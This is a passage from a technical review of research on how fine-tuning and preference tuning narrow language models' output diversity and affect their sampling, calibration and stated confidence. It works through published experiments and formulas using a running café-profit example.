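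Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each post-training stage on a story-writing task, using models with published intermediate checkpoints. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 26% compared with 15%. In a third set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then lowered it to 2.17. It fell less after SFT with a variant of DPO that keeps collecting comparisons of the model's latest answers.

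Preference tuning therefore contributes to the narrowing in each of these models, but its share varies widely.

Yang and colleagues also found that a few words can narrow a base model's output without further training. They generated replies with the base version of Llama 3 70B and let a smaller chat model supply a single word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the branching factor fell after them. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model had already learned.

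### Asking for another view

A model that describes a narrow range of outcomes by default does less harm if users can get a wider range by asking. For example, a café owner who is told only about steady trade can ask for the worst case, if the model can still describe it.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether training on one point of view damages that ability. The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. The questions cover six pairs of opposite values, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, for twelve copies per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

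The models soon chose the trained side by default. With SFT, they did so on nearly all the held-out questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. It extended to topics left out of training and to replies in the models' own words.

They then told the models which side to take. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides. The models were highly steerable before training and became less steerable as it continued. With DPO and RLHF, the weaker the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the less steerable they became. When steering failed on multiple-choice questions, the model gave the trained answer whichever side the researchers requested. Steering kept working for longer in free-form replies, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still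 argue for it.

Models that no longer followed an instruction usually couldn't identify which answer matched the requested view either, so they seem to fail more from not recognizing the right answer than from refusing to give it. When Dierking and colleagues trained the Llama models only to identify the matching answers, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. However, the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so part of the improvement in steerability may come from that similarity rather than from a fix to the underlying problem.

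The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial chatbots are trained for many goals. The damage appeared after SFT as well as preference tuning. The opposing answers differed in values, not in predictions. No one has tested whether a model that has learned to sound optimistic about new businesses can still describe a bad first year.

### More variety than the target

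Less variety than a base model has is not necessarily too little. To judge that, researchers need a target to compare with. Skobelev and colleagues used people's survey answers and programs, and they compared the probability that two independent answers match:

R = C(model) / C(target), where C = Σ pᵢ².

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers repeat more often than the target's, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. For the café's table, C is 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.34. A model that always predicted a gain of $30,000 would have a C of 1 and a ratio of 2.9. One that gave each of the four results 25% of the time would have a C of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.74.

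For programs, Skobelev and colleagues measured structural similarity instead of exact matches. Only the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The larger Qwen model had shown too little variety on the surveys, so the same model can err in either direction. Some of the extra variety may come from mistakes, since the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

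Further SFT on human answers could also move a model away from the human level before bringing it closer. The smaller Qwen model started close to the human level on the surveys, but a little training raised its ratio to 2.22 on one of them, and it took up to about 3,000 examples to recover.

A model with a ratio of exactly 1 could still forecast badly. If a model gave the café's four results probabilities of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, C would still be 0.34, but the $60,000 loss would look four times as likely as it is. None of the tasks in these experiments has a distribution of real outcomes to compare a model's answers with.

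## Sampling from a distribution and describing one

Researchers can give a model an exact target by stating a distribution in the prompt. If the prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a model that always answers A is wrong, even if A is a good answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee gave models many such requests. The models could write out the distributions almost perfectly, but their answers to repeated requests did not follow them.

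### Two hundred requests for one answer

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o at a sampling temperature of 1, with 200 separate requests for each target. When the target was "always 5", the model complied every time. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it answered A all 200 times. With the percentages swapped, it answered B all 200 times, so the percentages only determined which answer it repeated. When another prompt asked for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, the model answered 1 every time.

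The researchers scored the answers by total variation distance. For a model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B, half the sum of the absolute differences is

½ × (|1.00 − 0.70| + |0.00 − 0.30|) = 0.30.

30% of the answers, or 60 of the 200, would have to change from A to B to match the target. Always giving one answer scores 0.30 here, 0.50 for a fair coin and 0.80 for five equally likely numbers, so even a score of 0.30 can mean complete collapse.

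Raising the temperature to 2, the most OpenAI's interface allows, would not fix this. At temperature T, the odds between the top two answers are exp(g/T), where g is the gap between the scores the network gives them. For the 70/30 target the gap was 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at a temperature of 1. Reducing the odds to 7 to 3 would take a temperature of 14.75 / ln(7/3), or about 17. Without the instruction to answer B 30% of the time, the gap was only 6.5, so the instruction made B less likely.

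Jang and colleagues also tried seven changes to the prompt, such as telling the model about its bias or showing it 20 examples in the right proportions. The best change reduced the average distance over five targets from 0.52 to 0.43. One had the model use a standard sampling method, picking a random number between 0 and 1 and, for the 70/30 target, answering A if the number was below 0.7. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of requests, and when told to avoid 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

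### Describing the same distributions

The researchers tested description in two ways. In one, the model listed 20 answers in a single reply, in proportions that should match the target. In the other, it wrote out the probabilities and an ordinary computer program drew 200 answers from them. The table gives the distance from each target.

| Target | One answer per request | List of 20 answers | Written probabilities |
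|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely numbers | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fair coin | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Even a perfect sampler would be off by about 0.03 to 0.06 on average after 200 draws, so the distances in the last column are no larger than chance would produce.

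The lists were not really random either. Ten lists for the same target had their answers in almost the same order, and the lists for the fair coin tended to alternate between heads and tails. The model seems to have composed each list to fit the proportions. When the researchers asked for a "list" of one answer, the large errors returned.

Lists work less well for harder distributions. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked for 1,024 values in one reply and found that the lists could match uniform distributions reasonably well but not Gaussian (bell-shaped) ones. The Gaussian lists always began with numbers from a very small range. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), the best of 11 models passed a statistical test on 40% of distributions when it listed its draws together, and the median model passed on 7%. With one draw per request, 10 of the 11 models failed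 on every distribution. However, a model that cannot list a thousand Gaussian values may still be able to state their mean and standard deviation.

The more important limitation is that the prompt contained the target, so the model had to do little more than copy it. Another of Jang and colleagues' experiments required knowledge that was not in the prompt. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys while playing 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distance between the pooled answers and the actual survey results was 0.46. When the model instead estimated the results directly, in one reply per question, the distance was 0.22. Three smaller open models also did better when they described the results. Describing was much more accurate than sampling, but a distance of 0.22 still means that more than a fifth of the probability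 was on the wrong answers.

The gap between sampling and describing also appeared in five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their lists of 20 were always within 0.05 of the target, while their single answers were more than 0.20 away in 21 of 25 tests. The severity of the gap varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times it was asked for a random number from 1 to 100, whereas GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time.

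### Which training makes sampling worse

To see whether post-training causes the problem, the researchers compared base models with their tuned versions on the same five targets.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The base models sampled poorly too. All three were more than 0.20 from both uneven five-answer targets. Tuning did not make every result worse, since the tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, while its base model came only within 0.15.

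Mistral's tuned model is the most informative about preference tuning. According to public descriptions, its developer used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), yet the model's gap is larger than that of Llama, which was trained with RLHF. Preference tuning is therefore not necessary for the effect.

Preference tuning can still add to the error. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DPO increased the error by 0.090, slightly more than SFT (0.085). But DPO started from a model that SFT had already changed, so these figures do not show what DPO would do without SFT.

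More training does not by itself make sampling worse. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and continues pretraining on trillions more tokens, with a focus on code and no instruction tuning. Its average distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the tuned model.

Jang and colleagues gave the base models three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models none, which weakens the comparison between them. They therefore ran another test with identical prompts. They subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the tuned model's, then added different fractions of the difference back to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. About three quarters of Qwen's original gap remained when the prompts were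 identical, so the other quarter may have come from the prompts.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Suppose a user asks GPT-4o the 70/30 question 200 times and gets A every time. If the answers were independent draws from the model's estimate, the user could be 95% confident that the model gave B a probability below 1.5%. Yet the model puts B at about 30% when asked to write out the probabilities. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to measure the spread of outcomes. Ranges that researchers compute from token probabilities may be too narrow for the same reason.

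Disagreement between answers is not a reliable guide either. On the Pew questions, GPT-4o initially gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57 of 100 combinations of person and question. When the researchers randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description, the entropy of the repeated answers nearly quadrupled on average, although the prompts contained no new information about the people the model was playing. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The extra variety reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the survey results from 0.46 to 0.36, but direct description was still more accurate.

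All the good descriptions in these experiments were replies to explicit requests for a distribution. Someone who asks whether to open a café usually doesn't ask for one, and the model may then give only its favoured answer.

### Why correct forecasts vary less than outcomes

Some studies ask a model for one prediction about each of many people, then compare the spread of the predictions with the spread of the actual results. The predictions usually vary less. Correct predictions of the average result for similar people would also vary less than the actual results, so the narrower spread alone doesn't show that the model understates the spread of outcomes.

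To see why, let Y be the outcome, X the information the forecaster has, m(X) the average outcome among cases with that information, and μ the overall average. Each outcome's distance from the overall average has two parts:

Y − μ = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − μ).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance of Y on the left. On the right it gives the average square of each part, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because, among cases with the same X, the second part is constant and the first averages zero. The result is the law of total variance:

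Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]).

The first term on the right is the average variance among cases that look the same to the forecaster. The last term, the variance of correct average predictions, is smaller than the variance of the outcomes unless X completely determines the outcome.

Suppose the new cafés in a town have the same overall results as the café in the earlier example, and half are on busy streets and half on quiet ones.

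| Location | Lose $60,000 | Lose $10,000 | Gain $30,000 | Gain $90,000 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | +$30,000 |
| Quiet street | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | −$8,000 |

In thousands of dollars, the variance is 1,200 on busy streets and 976 on quiet ones, an average of 1,088. Each street type's mean is 19 away from the overall mean of 11, so the variance of the means is 19² = 361. Adding 361 to 1,088 gives 1,449, the variance of all the cafés. An adviser who knows only the street and gives every owner the correct mean produces forecasts with a standard deviation of $19,000, half that of the actual results. These forecasts are correct, but the adviser would be wrong to tell an owner on a busy street that the café will almost certainly gain about $30,000.

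### The predicted incomes of 6,041 Americans

The law matters for *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025), which compares predicted and actual incomes. Xie and Xie had ChatGPT predict the 2004 income of each of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey. The model first received each person's age, race and gender, then also their occupation, and finally their incomes from five earlier years. The *Chinese Journal of Sociology* has since accepted the article as *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026).

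When the model was given only age, race and gender, its predictions varied far less than the actual incomes, because it gave people with the same characteristics nearly the same figure. The variance grew as the model received more information, though the predictions still leaned towards the average. Xie and Xie conclude that generative models are inherently prone to "regression toward the mean". They argue that a model with a limited number of parameters has to simplify the unlimited variety of people, and that common settings such as a low sampling temperature narrow the output further.

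The income results don't require that explanation. Age, race and gender leave most of the differences in income unexplained, so even a perfect forecaster who knew only those facts would make predictions that vary much less than incomes do. Better information should make the predictions vary more, as it did here. Xie and Xie use the same law to explain why the variance grew, but it also implies that best guesses shouldn't be judged against the variance of actual incomes.

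Other tests could reveal a real error. Among people with a predicted income of $30,000, for example, the actual average should also be about $30,000. A regression of actual on predicted incomes should have a slope of 1, and a slope above 1 would mean that the predictions were too close together. If ChatGPT forecast gains of $20,000 for cafés on busy streets and $2,000 for those on quiet ones, but the true averages differed by $38,000 rather than $18,000, the slope would be about 2.1. This test would detect too little difference between groups. To find out whether the model underestimates the spread within a group, researchers would need to ask it for a range for each person and check how often the range contained the actual income.

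If a model is asked to invent realistic people instead of predicting each person's income, the invented incomes should vary as much as real ones, and any shortfall is an error in the model's sampling. The law also applies strictly only to predictions of the average, so predictions of the median or the most common income need not follow it.

The same caution applies to *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), which compares the life satisfaction that models predict from survey profiles with people's own answers. It reports that the models largely preserved the differences between social and economic groups but compressed the overall spread. If the predictions are best guesses, some compression is correct, because a profile cannot determine a person's satisfaction.

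### Training a model to sample

Further training can fix much of the sampling problem. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 post-trained models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. Every training prompt was a request for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and standard deviation.

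The researchers compared two ways of training on these prompts. One trains the model on the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the target is 7 with probability 20%, 12 with probability 30% and 15 with probability 50%, and the model writes one digit at a time. The first digit should be 1 with probability 80%, and after a 1 the next digit should be 2 with probability 37.5% and 5 with probability 62.5%. The other draws many answers from the target and trains the model to imitate them, as in ordinary SFT. With equal numbers of training steps, the two worked about equally well. SFT can therefore make a model sample better when its examples contain answers in the right proportions.

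Baldelli and colleagues tested the models on 12 types of distribution that were not in the training data, drawing 1,000 numbers for each prompt. They sorted the numbers, measured their average distance from the corresponding quantiles of the target distribution, and divided it by the width of that distribution's central 90%. For Qwen3 14B, this error fell from 0.25 to 0.10 with calculated probabilities and to 0.12 with sampled answers. Across the 12 models, the median improvement was a factor of two to four.

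Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. Qwen3 14B originally answered Wednesday 80% of the time when asked for a random day of the week. After either kind of training, its most common answer came up about 40% of the time. Eight of the 12 models improved on a benchmark that rewards answers for being both different and useful. GPT-OSS 20B gave more varied answers but scored lower because they were less useful.

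Overall, the training also substantially lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and most models did worse on the average of five general tests. A few medium-sized and large models, including Qwen3 14B, improved on that average. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without any reasoning may have made the models less likely to reason when a problem needs it.

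Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, started from base models instead. Their training data cover more than 90 tasks, from predicting one person's survey answers to drawing numbers from a normal distribution. Each example describes a task and then lists several outputs from the same source in random order. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by giving each plausible answer the right probability. It can then use the earlier outputs to adjust its probabilities for later ones.

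The researchers trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with the developers' base and chat versions. The developers' chat versions were worse than the base models at adjusting to examples in the prompt, with significantly lower accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher accuracy in 7. But on general capability tests, the chat versions were more often better than worse.

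On new tasks, Spectrum Tuning usually matched the base models' accuracy and often improved the calibration of their token probabilities. In one task, the models predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's other answers. The average difference between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.015 for the Gemma base model, 0.223 for the chat version and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning.

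Sorensen and colleagues trained their models to fit distributions, not to hold conversations, so their results do not show that an assistant could become as well calibrated without losing its other abilities.

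## Stated probabilities before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests the model on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It treats the probability GPT-4 gave each answer letter as the model's confidence and compares it with how often that letter was right. The two matched closely before post-training and much less well afterwards.

Researchers have since repeated the comparison with open models. Most found that post-training makes models overconfident, but they disagree about which stage is responsible and whether asking for a probability in words avoids the problem.

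### Calibration error and the Brier score

Most of these studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 50% confident in the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

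The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model states a probability q for answers that are right with frequency p, its average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term penalizes miscalibration. The term before it is smallest when p is close to 0 or 1, so the Brier score also rewards a model for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The ECE does not, so a model can get an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy for every answer.

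### Six models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested each tuned model with the same plain prompt as its base model, and again with the chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. The table gives the averages for the six pairs.

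| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The first increase in ECE, which the paper gives as 13.1%, is in percentage points. In relative terms, the error more than tripled. The chat template added another 2.7 points, about a sixth of the total increase, so most of the increase came from the training. The increase varied widely between models. With the chat template, the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421.

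The tuned models answered more questions correctly but had worse Brier scores. The paper describes scoring all four options for each question, but that would make Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 impossible at its accuracy of 58%. The scores probably cover only the option each model rated highest.

Someone who knew only a model's overall accuracy, a, and stated it as the probability that each answer was correct would have a Brier score of a(1 − a). All six base models beat that benchmark. With the chat template, four of the six tuned models did worse than it, though Qwen3 30B only narrowly. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.245 against a benchmark of 0.190, so a user would have learned more from its overall accuracy than from its confidence in each answer.

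### Which stage does the damage

These comparisons include no intermediate checkpoints, so they measure the effect of post-training as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory that predicts which stages should do harm.

Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, its average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining removes this kind of error when the network can easily correct it. To do so, the network must be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is easier for a trivia question than for a long calculation.

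More than 650 experiments tested the theory on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Each model answered a question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of replies that agreed in meaning. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were almost always well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Tuned models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right but appeared only slightly more often than the next most common.

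Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same penalty as pretraining, so in theory it can preserve calibration. Preference tuning replaces that penalty, so there is no theoretical reason to expect calibration afterwards. In the Mistral lineage, the version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' results for DPO, also on Mistral-7B.

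Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using GPT-4's rankings in place of human ones. The fine-tuning on example answers generally damaged calibration, and repeated passes through the data made it worse, but RLHF added no significant harm.

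Tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than tuning on conversations written by volunteers, even when the two sets were the same size. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the Alpaca examples are more alike. After one pass through the volunteers' conversations, LLaMA was better calibrated on MMLU than it had been before tuning.

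Zhu and colleagues' RLHF result is weaker evidence, and it can't show that ordinary RLHF is harmless to calibration. The reinforcement learning started from the model whose calibration had already suffered after three passes of training on Alpaca. It also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. In their SFT experiments, LoRA limited the damage to calibration, so it may have done the same during RLHF.

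In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute poor calibration to preference tuning. In preference collapse, a tuned model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the raters did, as in the earlier example where a 60% majority became 98%. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right.

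They tested four tuned models, three trained with DPO and one listed as trained with RLHF. The ECE ranged from 0.142 to 0.201 on a mixture of general, medical and science questions. They chose these models partly for their poor calibration and found Meta's official tuned Llama 3.1 8B decently calibrated, so their figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, who changed the weight on entropy, they didn't vary the preference tuning to see whether calibration changed with it.

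Xiao and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the miscalibration. The first was temperature scaling, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by a single factor without changing which answer ranks first. It reduced the ECE to between 0.060 and 0.113, so a large part of the problem was that the probabilities were generally too extreme. The second was further SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct letters. This reduced the ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065 and slightly improved accuracy, and judges liked the models' replies about as much as before.

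SFT on narrow data and the preference tuning that follows can therefore each damage calibration. The clearest evidence that preference tuning does this comes from versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. How much damage each stage does in a large commercial model is unknown.

### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also produce overconfidence, even though it doesn't involve anyone's preferences. Suppose that, on a model's evidence, answer A has a 60% chance of being correct and answer B has a 40% chance, and training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages a reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always gives A averages 0.60. Training therefore favours always giving A, and the model's confidence, measured by its own probabilities, approaches 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%.

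Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in this way and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. The model was badly overconfident before training and somewhat more so afterwards. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error on groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

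It isn't clear what the 0.88 and 0.98 measure. The paper defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, a product that would be close to zero for a long solution. The figures may instead be averages per token, but a high average does not mean the solution is likely to be right.

Ma and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence by having the model state its confidence after solving a problem and training the solution and the stated confidence with separate rewards. The reward for the stated confidence depends partly on how many of the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. If five of eight attempts were correct, for example, a stated confidence near 63% would earn a high reward. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and accuracy was about as high as with ordinary reinforcement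 learning. Two earlier methods that used a single reward for both accuracy and calibration improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

An overconfident model may still rank its answers usefully. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used three methods to further train copies of an already tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems. They then measured how concentrated the models' token probabilities were before, during and after the reasoning.

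After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning predicted success worse than chance. A problem the model could solve had higher confidence than one it couldn't only 32% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Confidence over the finished solution was much more useful. Limiting a majority vote to the most confident tenth of solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. For the copy trained by supervised fine-tuning, the same filter reduced accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

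These tests measure ranking, not calibration. A model that gave its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 98% would rank them perfectly and still be severely overconfident. The experiment also included no preference-tuned copy for comparison.

### Asking how sure the model is

A chatbot's stated confidence can be more accurate than its token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five tuned models on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. They compared each model's stated confidence with the share of ten repeated answers that agreed. The table shows GPT-4's calibration errors.

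| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One answer with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Best of four guesses with stated probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses helped most on the harder sets, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives before settling on a number. ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat had lower errors on all three sets with four guesses than with repeated answers. But Claude 1's single stated probabilities were worse than its repeated answers on two of the three sets. Phrases such as "almost certain" often worked about as well as numbers. Asking ChatGPT to reason first did not improve its stated confidence.

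This is another example of the gap between sampling and describing. Tian and colleagues showed that asking a model for its confidence is often better than estimating it by repeating the question. They didn't show that tuning improves stated confidence, because they collected no stated probabilities from base models. The stated probabilities weren't always good either, with an error of 0.198 on common misconceptions.

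The advantage of words did not hold in the six newer open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. For each MMLU question, they placed each of the four options in the model's reply in turn and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence in three ways, with these average calibration errors:

| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|
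| Probability of the token "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Written percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.501 |

Written percentages had a larger error than token probabilities in all six tuned models. These errors can't be compared with the 0.220 in the earlier MMLU test, because three quarters of the answers here were deliberately wrong. A model that wrote 100% every time would have an error of 0.75, and the tuned models' errors were fairly close to that. The test is also harder than Tian and colleagues' test, because the models had to judge answers they might never have chosen.

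The base models' written percentages were also poorly calibrated, and tuning made them worse. A base model's good token probabilities therefore don't mean that its advice would have given a café owner the right odds.

Part of the error depends on who appears to have given the answer. When the researchers moved the same answer from the model's reply to the user's message, the tuned models' written confidence fell by an average of 18 percentage points, and their calibration error fell by 0.179. GPT-5.2's written confidence fell by 11 points. A user can try this by pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right.

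Even then, the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, although only one option could be right. When the answers appeared as the models' own, the totals ranged from 198% to 315%. Asking for the probabilities of all possible outcomes together, and checking that they add up to 100%, would at least expose this error.

### Forecasts of real events

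Forecasting questions test advice more directly than trivia questions do, because no one can look up the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that search for evidence and reason about it before they forecast. Some of these systems have approached the accuracy of human forecasters on selected question sets, but calibration problems remain common.

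Tuned models might give probabilities that are too close to 50% or too extreme. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Nel tested five leading models of the time on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all about events after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning effort set to extra high, had comparable accuracy but an ECE of 0.395.

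Hedging is unlikely to explain an ECE of 0.395. If a model assigned 50% to every event, its ECE would be the difference between 50% and the share of events that happened. That difference would reach 0.395 only if about 10% or 90% of the events happened.

Nel also compared the models with a forecaster who gives every event the average rate, using the Brier skill score:

Skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / average-rate forecaster's Brier score).

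If 40% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 40% scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A model that scored 0.30 would have a skill score of −0.25. Only one of the five models had a positive skill score, so users of the other four would have done at least as well with the average rate.

The small number of questions makes the exact errors uncertain. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 300 forecasts were spread evenly over ten groups, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.06. That is half of Claude Opus 4.5's error but a small part of GPT-5.2's. Nel tested no base models, so the results show that the finished models were overconfident, but not that tuning caused it. The results also come from a single benchmark, and models could still hedge on other questions or when asked differently.

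### Odds and amounts

An overconfident probability understates the spread of a bet with two known results. If the results differ by an amount D and one has probability p, the standard deviation is D × √(p(1 − p)). At a true probability of 70%, this is 0.46 × D. An adviser who states 90% implies 0.30 × D, about a third less. An adviser who hedges by stating 55% overstates the spread, at 0.50 × D.

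Most choices have more than two possible results, and the probability of one event doesn't show how large a gain or loss could be. The café from the earlier example has a 50% chance of losing money. A second café might have a 50% chance of losing $2,000 and a 50% chance of gaining $24,000. Both have the same chance of a loss and the same mean gain of $11,000. But the standard deviation is about $38,000 for the first and $13,000 for the second, and only the first could lose $60,000. A model could be perfectly calibrated on the question "Will this café lose money?" without being able to distinguish the two cafés.

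Xu and colleagues treat event forecasts and numerical forecasts as two forms of the same task, reporting a distribution for something not yet observed. When the target is an amount of money, the distribution covers all the possible amounts. The chance of a loss is the total probability below zero. This is one point on the cumulative distribution, so many different distributions can give the same chance of a loss.

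An owner can learn more by asking about several thresholds. The chance of losing more than $50,000 is 10% for the first café and zero for the second. Good calibration on common events is weak evidence that a model will get such rare ones right. If a model gave the first café a 2% chance of that loss, its expected Brier score would be only (0.02 − 0.10)² = 0.0064 above the 0.09 of a perfect forecast, yet the owner would think a ruinous loss was a fifth as likely as it is. Asking the model for a range of amounts tests more directly whether it knows how large the losses could be.

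## Stated ranges for uncertain quantities

Researchers have collected thousands of stated ranges from recent models, and the ranges usually contain the true value less often than their confidence levels imply. The shortfall varies with the model, the subject and probably the wording of the request.

### A thousand questions from the news

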